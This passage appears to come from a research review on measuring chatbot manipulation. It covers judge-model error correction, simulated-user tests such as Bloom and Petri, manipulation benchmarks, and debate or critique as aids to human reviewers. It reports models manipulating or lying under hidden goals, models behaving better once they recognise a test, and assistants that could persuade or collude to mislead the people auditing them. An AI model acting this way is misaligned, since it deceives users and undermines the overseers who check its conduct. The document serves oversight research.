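However, a judge's error rates may well depend on which chatbot wrote the transcripts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to exam questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one model's validation labels for both put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero.

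The correction made things worse because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. With separate validation labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but put Gemma about 15 points ahead.

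Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a correction, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. That is sensible, but a high J does not guarantee a stable corrected rate when the behaviour is rare. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a J of 0.899, but its corrected rate was unstable.

A developer comparing a new chatbot with an old one could easily make the same mistake. Suppose both manipulate in 0.076% of conversations, but the new one does so more subtly, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. Using the old validation labels, the developer would calculate a rate of 0.038% for the new chatbot and wrongly conclude that manipulation had halved. Training the new chatbot against the judge would tend to make its manipulation subtler in this way. The developer could notice the problem by reading 20,000 unflagged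 transcripts from the new chatbot, which would contain about eight missed cases rather than the one or two expected at 90% sensitivity.

New human labels seem unavoidable when a judge is used on a new kind of task. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that each answer is correct. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. A simple adjustment can often improve a judge's calibration on one kind of task. But in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee such an improvement on a new kind of task using only old labels and unlabelled new material. Two new tasks could look identical to the judge but have different correct answers, so any adjustment that suited one would be wrong for the other.

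In the experiments, an adjustment based on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for one carried over from another task. Most of the judges were small models, and automatic rules supplied most of the correct answers. Sixteen labels were enough only because correct and incorrect answers were both common, whereas 16 random conversations with a chatbot would almost certainly include no manipulation.

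Landesberg and Narayan (2025) make this kind of check routine in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They fit a correction on one version of a chatbot, then collect a small set of trusted labels for each other version to test whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the developer has to fit a new correction or stop reporting an absolute score for that version. The correction worked well on three other versions, but for a fourth, which the researchers had made deliberately unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average, and the check detected the error. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, though, so the experiment shows how to correct a cheap judge to agree with an expensive one, which may have its own biases.

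### Errors in the trusted labels

All of these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. In prediction-powered inference, the judge's average is added once and subtracted once, so on average it cancels out, leaving the rate the human labellers would have reported if they had read everything. If they overlook some kinds of manipulation, the corrected figure omits those too, however many conversations the judge reads. If a false claim about the fund's fees deceives both the judge and the reviewers, their labels agree and there is no difference to correct.

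Even rare reviewer mistakes can badly distort the estimate for the unflagged group, where each label stands for 50 conversations. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless transcript in a thousand manipulative, they will find about 20 false cases among the 20,000 unflagged transcripts they read. Those would add 1,000 false cases to the estimate, more than the 760 real ones. Reviewers can mostly prevent this by having several people check every unflagged transcript that someone calls manipulative, which is practical because there are so few. But finding the manipulative transcripts that reviewers overlooked would mean rereading the other 19,980.

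Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree about the right label or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. For manipulation, the choice of rule can matter more than the judge's errors. It changed the rate for the film dialogues in *MentalManip* by up to 28 percentage points. Even a perfect correction would only bring a judge's figure to the rate under the team's chosen rule.

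## Can AI systems write the tests that people cannot?

When one conversation in 1,300 is harmful, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. A developer can instead have a language model play a user who asks about moving his savings, let the chatbot reply, and have a judge model label the exchange. The developer can run that conversation hundreds of times before release, changing one detail at a time.

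### From a description to a score

Anthropic has released two free tools for such tests, Petri and Bloom. Petri is for exploring how a model behaves. An auditor model simulates users and software tools in many different situations, and a judge model scores what the tested model does. Bloom measures one behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool gets from a description of that behaviour to a score.

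The researcher writes a short description of the behaviour and can add example transcripts. For "delusional sycophancy", the researchers described an AI that validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. A language model expands the description into a fuller account of how the behaviour comes about, then writes scenarios, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the tested model. A model plays the user and adapts to the tested model's replies until it has brought out the behaviour or run out of turns. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

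The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. The simulated user is trying to bring out the behaviour, so the rate measures how often a persistent tester succeeds. Ordinary users may encounter the behaviour far less often.

To check the scores, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with those of about a dozen judge models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. That is good agreement, but there were only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours. The researchers had also picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach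 than on borderline cases alone. In addition, they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

In another check, which needed no human labels, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or encouraging emotional attachment, and tested them alongside the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every quirk except self-promotion. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Planted quirks are probably more blatant than anything a chatbot picks up in training, so this check is weak evidence that Bloom can detect subtle manipulation.

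### Six environments and no common ranking

Bloom generates new scenarios for each behaviour. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) instead built six fixed environments and varied framing, incentive and difficulty in each. Framing has five levels, from instructions that require honesty to instructions that permit misrepresentation. Incentive has three levels, from no reward or penalty to a large one. Difficulty also has three levels, based on how large the obstacles to the model's goal are, such as defects in the product it has to sell. The researchers ran six models through every combination, which came to 13,590 scenarios.

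| Environment | The model's task | What the score measures | Strongest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Split 100 tokens with a copy of itself, in proportion to how much each claims to value them | Overstating its own valuation by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Argue the false side of a factual question | How far three juror models move towards that side | Difficulty |
| Village | Decide how much to pay into a common pool | Share of its tokens it keeps | Framing |
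| Sales | Answer a buyer's five questions about a product | Share of misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
| Committee | Rate four candidates while secretly affiliated with one | Extra points for that candidate | Difficulty |
| Inbox | Sort a user's emails under a hidden instruction that discourages passing on one topic | How much more often it wrongly sidelines that topic | Framing |

The scores come from fixed rules, so they don't depend on a judge model. In the sales environment, they matched a person's judgment on all 30 answers that the researchers checked.

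In that environment, the quality of the product mattered over three times as much as the framing. If the product was good, the model could tell the truth and still make the sale. A developer who tested a chatbot only with a good fund to sell might therefore conclude that it was honest. In bargaining, five of the models almost stopped lying when the penalty was so large that lying was never worthwhile, but Llama 3.3 lied almost as often as before.

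Zaman and colleagues propose a general rule that difficulty matters most where a model can misrepresent facts, while framing or incentives matter most where it can misrepresent what it will do. They developed the rule on the first five environments and registered a prediction for the sixth, the inbox, before running it. The prediction held, and framing had about six times the effect of difficulty. But the evidence is weak, because a test that allows for there being only six environments gives a p-value of 0.106. The classification of environments is also debatable, since a false valuation in bargaining looks like a misstated fact.

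They also conclude that merely telling a model about an incentive has little effect. That was true in sales, where "You earn 100 points per successful sale" barely changed the answers, but not in the committee, where the incentive was also just a sentence in the instructions and had a clear effect.

The researchers then ranked the six models in each of the first five environments by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The rank correlation between two environments averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs, so a model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7% of its tokens in the village and gave its favoured candidate 19.7 extra points on a 20-point scale, but only 19% of its answers to the buyer were misleading or false.

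If a developer averaged the five results into a single manipulation score, the models' ranking would depend largely on which environments were included. Dropping the debate or adding a second sales test could change which model looked safest. A bank choosing a chatbot to talk to customers about funds would learn more from the sales result alone.

How much the 0.055 reveals about manipulation itself is less clear. With six models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically lands about 0.45 away from zero by chance. Averaging ten pairs reduces this to about 0.14, so a strong common tendency is unlikely but a weak one is possible. The environments also measure different things. The sales score is a measure of propensity, whereas the debate score is closer to efficacy, and Akbulut and colleagues had already found that one does not consistently predict the other. Keeping tokens in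 the village is selfish, but it doesn't influence anyone. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may come from these differences and not from models that manipulate in one setting and behave honestly in the next. (It is also uncertain which versions of two models took part, because the appendix lists GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 under the labels GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.)

### A hidden goal and a list of weaknesses

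*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations much more like those the ten reviewers read. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally between emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, civic issues, consumer advice and life planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of them from a few handmade examples, and the researchers removed repetitive or illogical ones. In one of the examples, which resembles the case of the man with the savings, someone close to retirement who cannot accept any loss is choosing between bank deposits and products that offer higher returns but carry risks they don't understand.

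GPT-4o played the user for four turns in each conversation and also served as the judge, rating each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of 150, and each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine models. Most of the models with high general ability were in this group, but GPT-5.4 was not, so ability alone doesn't explain the scores.

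The most common strategies were excessive flattery and empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and posing as neutral while steering the user. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying something the user had experienced. Models tended to blur definitions and endorse mistaken beliefs early on, fabricate facts and authority in the middle, and use emotional pressure towards the end. Someone who read only the opening exchange would miss much of the manipulation.

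These scores come from models that were instructed to steer people. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had to write a plan for reaching the goal before each reply. The judge also read these plans. It was instructed that even one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should not give a zero lightly. These instructions probably raised every model's total.

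The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted. Resistance was much lower where manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each category. The study's design produced part of this result, because the researchers had told the simulated user to waver with a probability of 30–60% whenever the chatbot targeted a weakness, and the same judge gave both ratings.

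To validate the judge, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 conversations from six of the models, with two annotators per conversation. The judge's totals were mostly between 20 and 40, while some annotators used a range from 0 to 120, so Yue and colleagues rescaled every annotator's scores to the same average and spread. They consider the resulting correlation of 0.459 with the judge's scores strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

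That seems too generous. The judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the human scores (the square of the correlation). The very small p-value means only that the correlation is not zero. Rescaling also removed any difference in overall level, so the comparison can't show whether a total of 30 should have been 10 or 60. Averages over 1,000 conversations can still reveal real differences between models, unless the judge consistently favours one model's style.

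Changing only a model's instructions gives more convincing results. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its average score fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Pressing it to achieve a particular outcome raised both scores. With GPT-5.4, neither change made much difference to the simulated user's resistance.

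### Simulated users are too easy to deal with

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The models were more cooperative than the people and more alike in style. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else where a person might have complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

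Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other on a 100-point index of similarity to real users, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o, which played the user in *CogManip*, scored 71.2 overall but only 31.5 for communication style, on which people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

Customer service involves little persuasion, but simulated users also seem to change their minds differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared which arguments changed the minds of people and language models, and found only slight agreement (kappa between 0.079 and 0.178). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so tests with simulated users could underestimate how well appeals to guilt and fear work. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled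 environments* (2026), language models also failed to predict how convincing people found individual comments, and their simulations were promising only when the models were given each person's initial belief.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message in a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. About half of the participants barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually moved part of the way back. Ordinary simulated users did not reproduce this pattern, so the researchers built one that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs. It splits each message into claims, updates the beliefs each claim is relevant to, and then has a language model write the reply.

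A judge model scored the new simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for being human-like, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for an ordinary simulator's. However, *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that human-like conversations don't guarantee accurate results. The choice of simulator also affected how Moore and colleagues' persuaders ranked. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulator towards the persuader's position and the new one slightly away from it.

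Some evidence is more favourable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study in which a change in conditions affected real participants and their simulated twins by similar amounts. If that holds for manipulation, simulations could show which of two conditions is worse even when their absolute figures are wrong. Google DeepMind's comparison fits this, since its simulated conversations exaggerated the rate of manipulation but the same set of instructions was still the worse one.

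### Scenarios that nobody thought of

A test can only find manipulation in situations that its author, human or machine, included. Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In a test for a quirk that makes a chatbot increasingly cheerful, the average gap between the model altered to have this quirk and the ordinary model was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points when the other models did.

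A large set of conversations can also cover few situations. Zaman and colleagues' 13,590 scenarios include only 15 products to sell and six inboxes. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 scenarios consist of ten ideas and four variations on each. Running more variations makes the result for those ten ideas more precise, but a chatbot that pressures people only when they mention their children would still pass if none of the ten includes a parent.

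Transluce, an AI research organisation, uses reinforcement learning to train "investigator agents" to find inputs that bring out a specified behaviour in a model. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how one agent learned to play an anxious, depressed user and got a chatbot to recommend self-harm, something the chatbot rarely did. The search still needs a description of the behaviour, so it won't find a form of manipulation that nobody has described.

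Ideas for tests can also come from real conversations. To test for delusional sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom two examples from actual use. The ten reviewers could also give Bloom the manipulative conversations they confirm, and each could be the starting point for hundreds of tests.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Gupta and colleagues found that four of their 16 models repeatedly showed signs of recognising the tests. Zaman and colleagues did not measure this.

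Developers can make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that has the auditor model revise implausible messages before sending them. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models wrote that they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how often models notice a test without writing it down.

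More realistic tests made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models overlooked them. A lower rate of misconduct in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from actual use. A judge model mistook simulated coding transcripts for real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. In scenarios with very high stakes or an implausible premise, the task itself still revealed that it was a test. Tests for everyday manipulation may be easier to disguise, since people do ask chatbots about their savings. OpenAI has a new model continue past conversations, which avoids an invented opening but tests only one reply at a time.

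### From a test score to a rate

Suppose a chatbot pressures the simulated customer in 30% of tests where the honest answer would lose the sale, and never in any other test. If such situations make up one in 1,000 real conversations, manipulation occurs in 0.03% of them. If they make up one in 50, it occurs in 0.6%. In general, prevalence is the sum over all situations of

share of conversations in that situation × rate of manipulation in that situation

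A simulated test estimates only the second factor, and only if the simulated customer behaves enough like a real one. Schwettmann makes the same point about investigator agents, which can find what triggers a behaviour but not how likely the trigger is in real use. Anthropic advises readers to use Petri's scores mainly for comparisons, because the absolute values depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of scenarios. Extrapolating from a small test to millions of queries doesn't solve this, because the test queries must still resemble the real ones.

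To estimate the first factor, the ten reviewers could have a judge model sort real conversations by situation, which is probably easier than recognising manipulation. They would still have to read some real transcripts from each situation to check that the chatbot treats real customers as it treated simulated ones.

A single transcript is enough to show that a model can manipulate under certain conditions, if a person confirms the label. Repeating the test with one condition changed can show what makes the behaviour more common, which a developer needs to know to fix it. But simulated conversations cannot show how much the pressure would have affected the man with the savings, no matter how many are run.

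## Does AI assistance make human judges better, or easier to mislead?

Corrections to a judge model and checks on simulated tests are only as reliable as the trusted labels they use. Labeling takes time and knowledge that a reviewer may not have. An AI assistant can help, for example by looking up a fund's terms or pointing out a sentence that the reviewer skimmed, but it might also persuade the reviewer to choose the wrong label.

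Suppose one of the ten reviewers draws this conversation. A man asks whether to move $40,000 of savings into a riskier fund. The chatbot tells him that the fund has gained 9% a year over the past five years. This is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the fund lost a third of its value in the year before those five. It then says that a father who loved his children would not still be hesitating, and falsely claims that the offer closes at midnight. The reviewer has five minutes and has never heard of the fund.

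### Critique, decomposition and debate

An assistant can critique a conversation by listing what is wrong with it. Here it might quote the remark about loving fathers and report that the seller's website mentions no deadline. The reviewer can then check two specific points instead of searching the whole conversation for problems. Leike (2023) justifies this approach in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* by arguing that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. A programmer who is shown a possible bug can confirm it much faster than she could find it herself. Leike also describes an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a language model, though he calls the effect fairly subtle.

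Decomposition splits the judgement into smaller questions. Does the offer have a deadline? How did the fund do over ten years, and does the chatbot mention the bad year? Does any sentence appeal to the man's guilt instead of telling him something about the fund? An assistant or a second reviewer can answer each question separately, and the first reviewer combines the answers. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a training method based on this idea in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI system, each working on part of the question. Developers train the system to imitate the combined answer, then use the improved system as the assistant for harder questions.

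Decomposition depends on somebody choosing the right questions. If nobody asks about the fund's earlier history, the omitted loss goes unnoticed. When a chatbot manipulates someone gradually, each part of the conversation can look harmless, so at least one question has to be about the conversation as a whole.

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, here the reviewer. One argues that the conversation is manipulative, pointing to the deadline. The other replies that the man asked for frank advice and that the quoted return is accurate. The first responds that the return is accurate only because the chatbot started counting after the crash. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*, also in 2018. They hypothesized that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

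A debate can also reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose the verdict depends on three claims, each of these depends on three more, and so on for five levels. A reviewer checking every claim at the bottom level would have to read 3⁵, or 243. In a debate, the opponent attacks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows a single path of five claims. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could in principle settle a much larger class of problems by judging a debate than by checking one proposed proof (PSPACE instead of NP, in complexity theory). In practice, debaters may attack the wrong claim and judges may prefer the better speaker.

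### When debate helps the judge

Experiments from 2024 gave debate some support. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The human judges could not read the story, but a program confirmed which of the debaters' quotes came from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

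Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models as the judges. Debate always beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate was clearly better only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In mathematics, coding and logic, the results of that comparison were mixed.

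This limits how much debate can help the ten reviewers. The debaters might know the fund's history when the reviewer doesn't, which would put the reviewer in a similar position to the judges who couldn't see the story. But when the question is whether the remark about loving fathers counts as manipulation, the reviewer can read the same sentence as the debaters. A debate could still bring out a consideration the reviewer had missed, but these experiments give little reason to expect a large gain.

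Judges also differ in how much they benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. They judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and the improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people with mainstream beliefs. So debate helped less for the people whose beliefs probably needed more correction. Language models that played judges with various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

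*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. People's accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it provides no real evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over.

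We also don't know how long debate will keep working as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested models of different ability in four kinds of game, with one model playing an overseer and another playing a system trying to get past it. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

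### Evidence or a verdict?

Google DeepMind has studied how much an assistant should tell a reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. The assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

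The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for majority votes. Letting people decide those 280 and the assistant decide the rest raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

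The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance on these harder sentences, with a separate group of raters for each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy with some of the nine kinds.

| What the raters saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
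| Arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results and quotes significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the assistant was right, but they over-relied on it, following it when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

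Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. If a is the share of cases in which the assistant is right, then

change in accuracy = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when it was right. It was right 60.5% of the time, so a loss of about 23 points when it was wrong would cancel the gain. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same gain and loss would have left raters about 11 points better off.

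This helps explain why another experiment had a better result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who never respond to a claim. Reviewers assessed each legal requirement for such a ruling separately, a form of decomposition. They did worse than the assistant on every requirement when they worked without it. With its help, they followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that people otherwise got right, but they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

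The debate arm of the Google DeepMind experiment neither helped nor harmed raters. Jain and colleagues point out that it was a weak form of debate. Each side spoke only once, nobody had trained the model to argue for both verdicts, and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version. They may have ignored the debate, in which case the lack of harm is little evidence that debate makes reviewers harder to mislead.

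Practice changed the results too. Majority votes on the 280 sentences by raters who saw the quotes brought accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%. But some of these raters had taken part before, so part of the improvement may have come from experience. In a later round, individual raters without help improved to 82.7% on the whole set. The quotes no longer made a significant difference on the harder sentences, and showing the assistant's verdict and confidence along with everything else made raters significantly worse. So a company that tests an assistant on new reviewers has to test it again once those reviewers have experience.

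To divide conversations between a judge model and people, as Google DeepMind did with the sentences, a company would need a judge whose confidence reliably indicates when it is right about manipulation. If the judge is confident but wrong about conversations that contain appeals to guilt, no person will review them.

### Warnings about manipulation itself

None of the experiments so far has tested how well assisted judges recognise manipulation. Two studies from 2026 tested assistance against manipulation, but they assisted the people talking to the chatbot rather than judges.

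In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject of their choice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags named the kind of pressure in each manipulative reply, and these participants could click to see the phrase highlighted and explained. The beliefs of participants who got warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of those who didn't.

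However, the warnings came from the chatbot's own plans, not from a detector. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan choosing which tactic to use, and the software took the tags from that plan. The researchers had first tried using a language model to find the tactics from the text. Two researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately with each other (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). The language model's agreement with them was hardly better than chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11).

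The chatbot was also manipulative in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings taught people to tell good advice from bad or only made them distrust all of it. Either effect helps protect someone using a manipulative chatbot, but a reviewer who distrusts every conversation would flag all the harmless ones too.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a real detector in *AI Watchdog*. While 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot, a second language model checked each reply for five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In one group, an animated dog barked at suspicious replies and showed a warning that the user could dismiss. This group followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% among people who had no help. Neither requiring people to write a response to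 each warning nor explaining the five patterns to them beforehand significantly reduced this share, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Participants could also flag any reply they thought was manipulative. In every group, including the one with the barking dog, at least half the participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and overall 80% flagged none. Participants flagged flattery least often, at 4%, and followed the suggestions that came with it most often, at 77%. The warnings made people less likely to do what the chatbot wanted without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. The change in behaviour matters most for users, but the ten reviewers' job is to identify manipulation, so a warning that works for users might not improve the reviewers' labels at all.

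### How persuasive could an assistant be?

An assistant that can explain a correct verdict convincingly can probably do the same for an incorrect one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of current models with that of skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

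In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament with over a thousand entrants, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, been paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

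Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

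The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

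The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. An assistant that gives the reviewer twenty reasons why the conversation about the fund is harmless could therefore be convincing even if several of the reasons are wrong.

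These results may not apply directly to reviewers, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade, and participants were giving opinions on policy and were not paid to find mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Most of the effect also faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after five to ten months. This does little to protect labelling, because a reviewer records the label within minutes of reading the argument.

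An assistant could also become persuasive without anyone asking it to. If its developers reward it when reviewers accept its critiques, it can learn to sound convincing, just as a chatbot trained on approval can.

### Mistakes that nobody in the room can find

Even an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone can make the same mistakes as the chatbot it examines. If both learned from sales material in which urgency is normal, the assistant may not flag a midnight deadline as odd. METR's investigators had a related problem when their analysis agents adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

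Using two assistants helps only as far as their mistakes differ. If each misses a share m of manipulative conversations and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each misses 20%, together they miss 4% when their mistakes are unrelated, 12% when their mistakes have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same conversations. In the last case, the reviewer gets two reassuring reports on each missed conversation instead of one, and is probably more confident in the wrong label.

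Other arguments contain an error that neither debater can locate. Suppose the chatbot supports its advice with a hundred-step retirement forecast that includes assumptions about inflation, taxes and returns. Every step looks reasonable, but one is wrong and reverses the conclusion. The opposing debater may be fairly sure the forecast is too good to be true. But if it has time to examine only ten steps at random, it has a one in ten chance of finding the error. If it misses the error, it can only say there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound forecast.

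Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They make it harder for a debate to lead the judge to the false claim by following a single line of reasoning, because the opponent doesn't know which line to follow. This is a bigger problem for expert advice that depends on long chains of reasoning than for the remark about loving fathers, which is a single sentence.

### Safeguards

The usual safeguard against a persuasive assistant is a second one that argues the other side, since each then has a reason to expose the other's tricks. This works only if the two really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists as a limitation that its simple form of debate assumes both sides will faithfully argue against each other. Two copies of one model might not, and both debaters might manipulate the judge in opposite directions. The more persuasive debater might also win regardless of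 the facts. A company can check for that by running each debate twice, with the models switching sides the second time. Reviewers are judging the debater instead of the facts if they keep siding with the same model whichever verdict it defends.

It also helps to require evidence that the reviewer can check. The assistant would have to quote the line it objects to, and a program could confirm that the line is in the transcript. Claims about the fund would need a quote from its published terms. The success of search results and quotes in the Google DeepMind experiment supports this approach. So do the results on persuasion, because people who can't sense which claims are false need another way to find out. A word limit would keep the assistant from overwhelming the reviewer with claims, though it could also make the assistant omit something important.

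Accurate quotes can still mislead. The chatbot's figure of 9% a year would pass such a check, and an assistant could defend the conversation by selecting true sentences. To catch the omitted loss, someone has to ask what the chatbot should have said but didn't.

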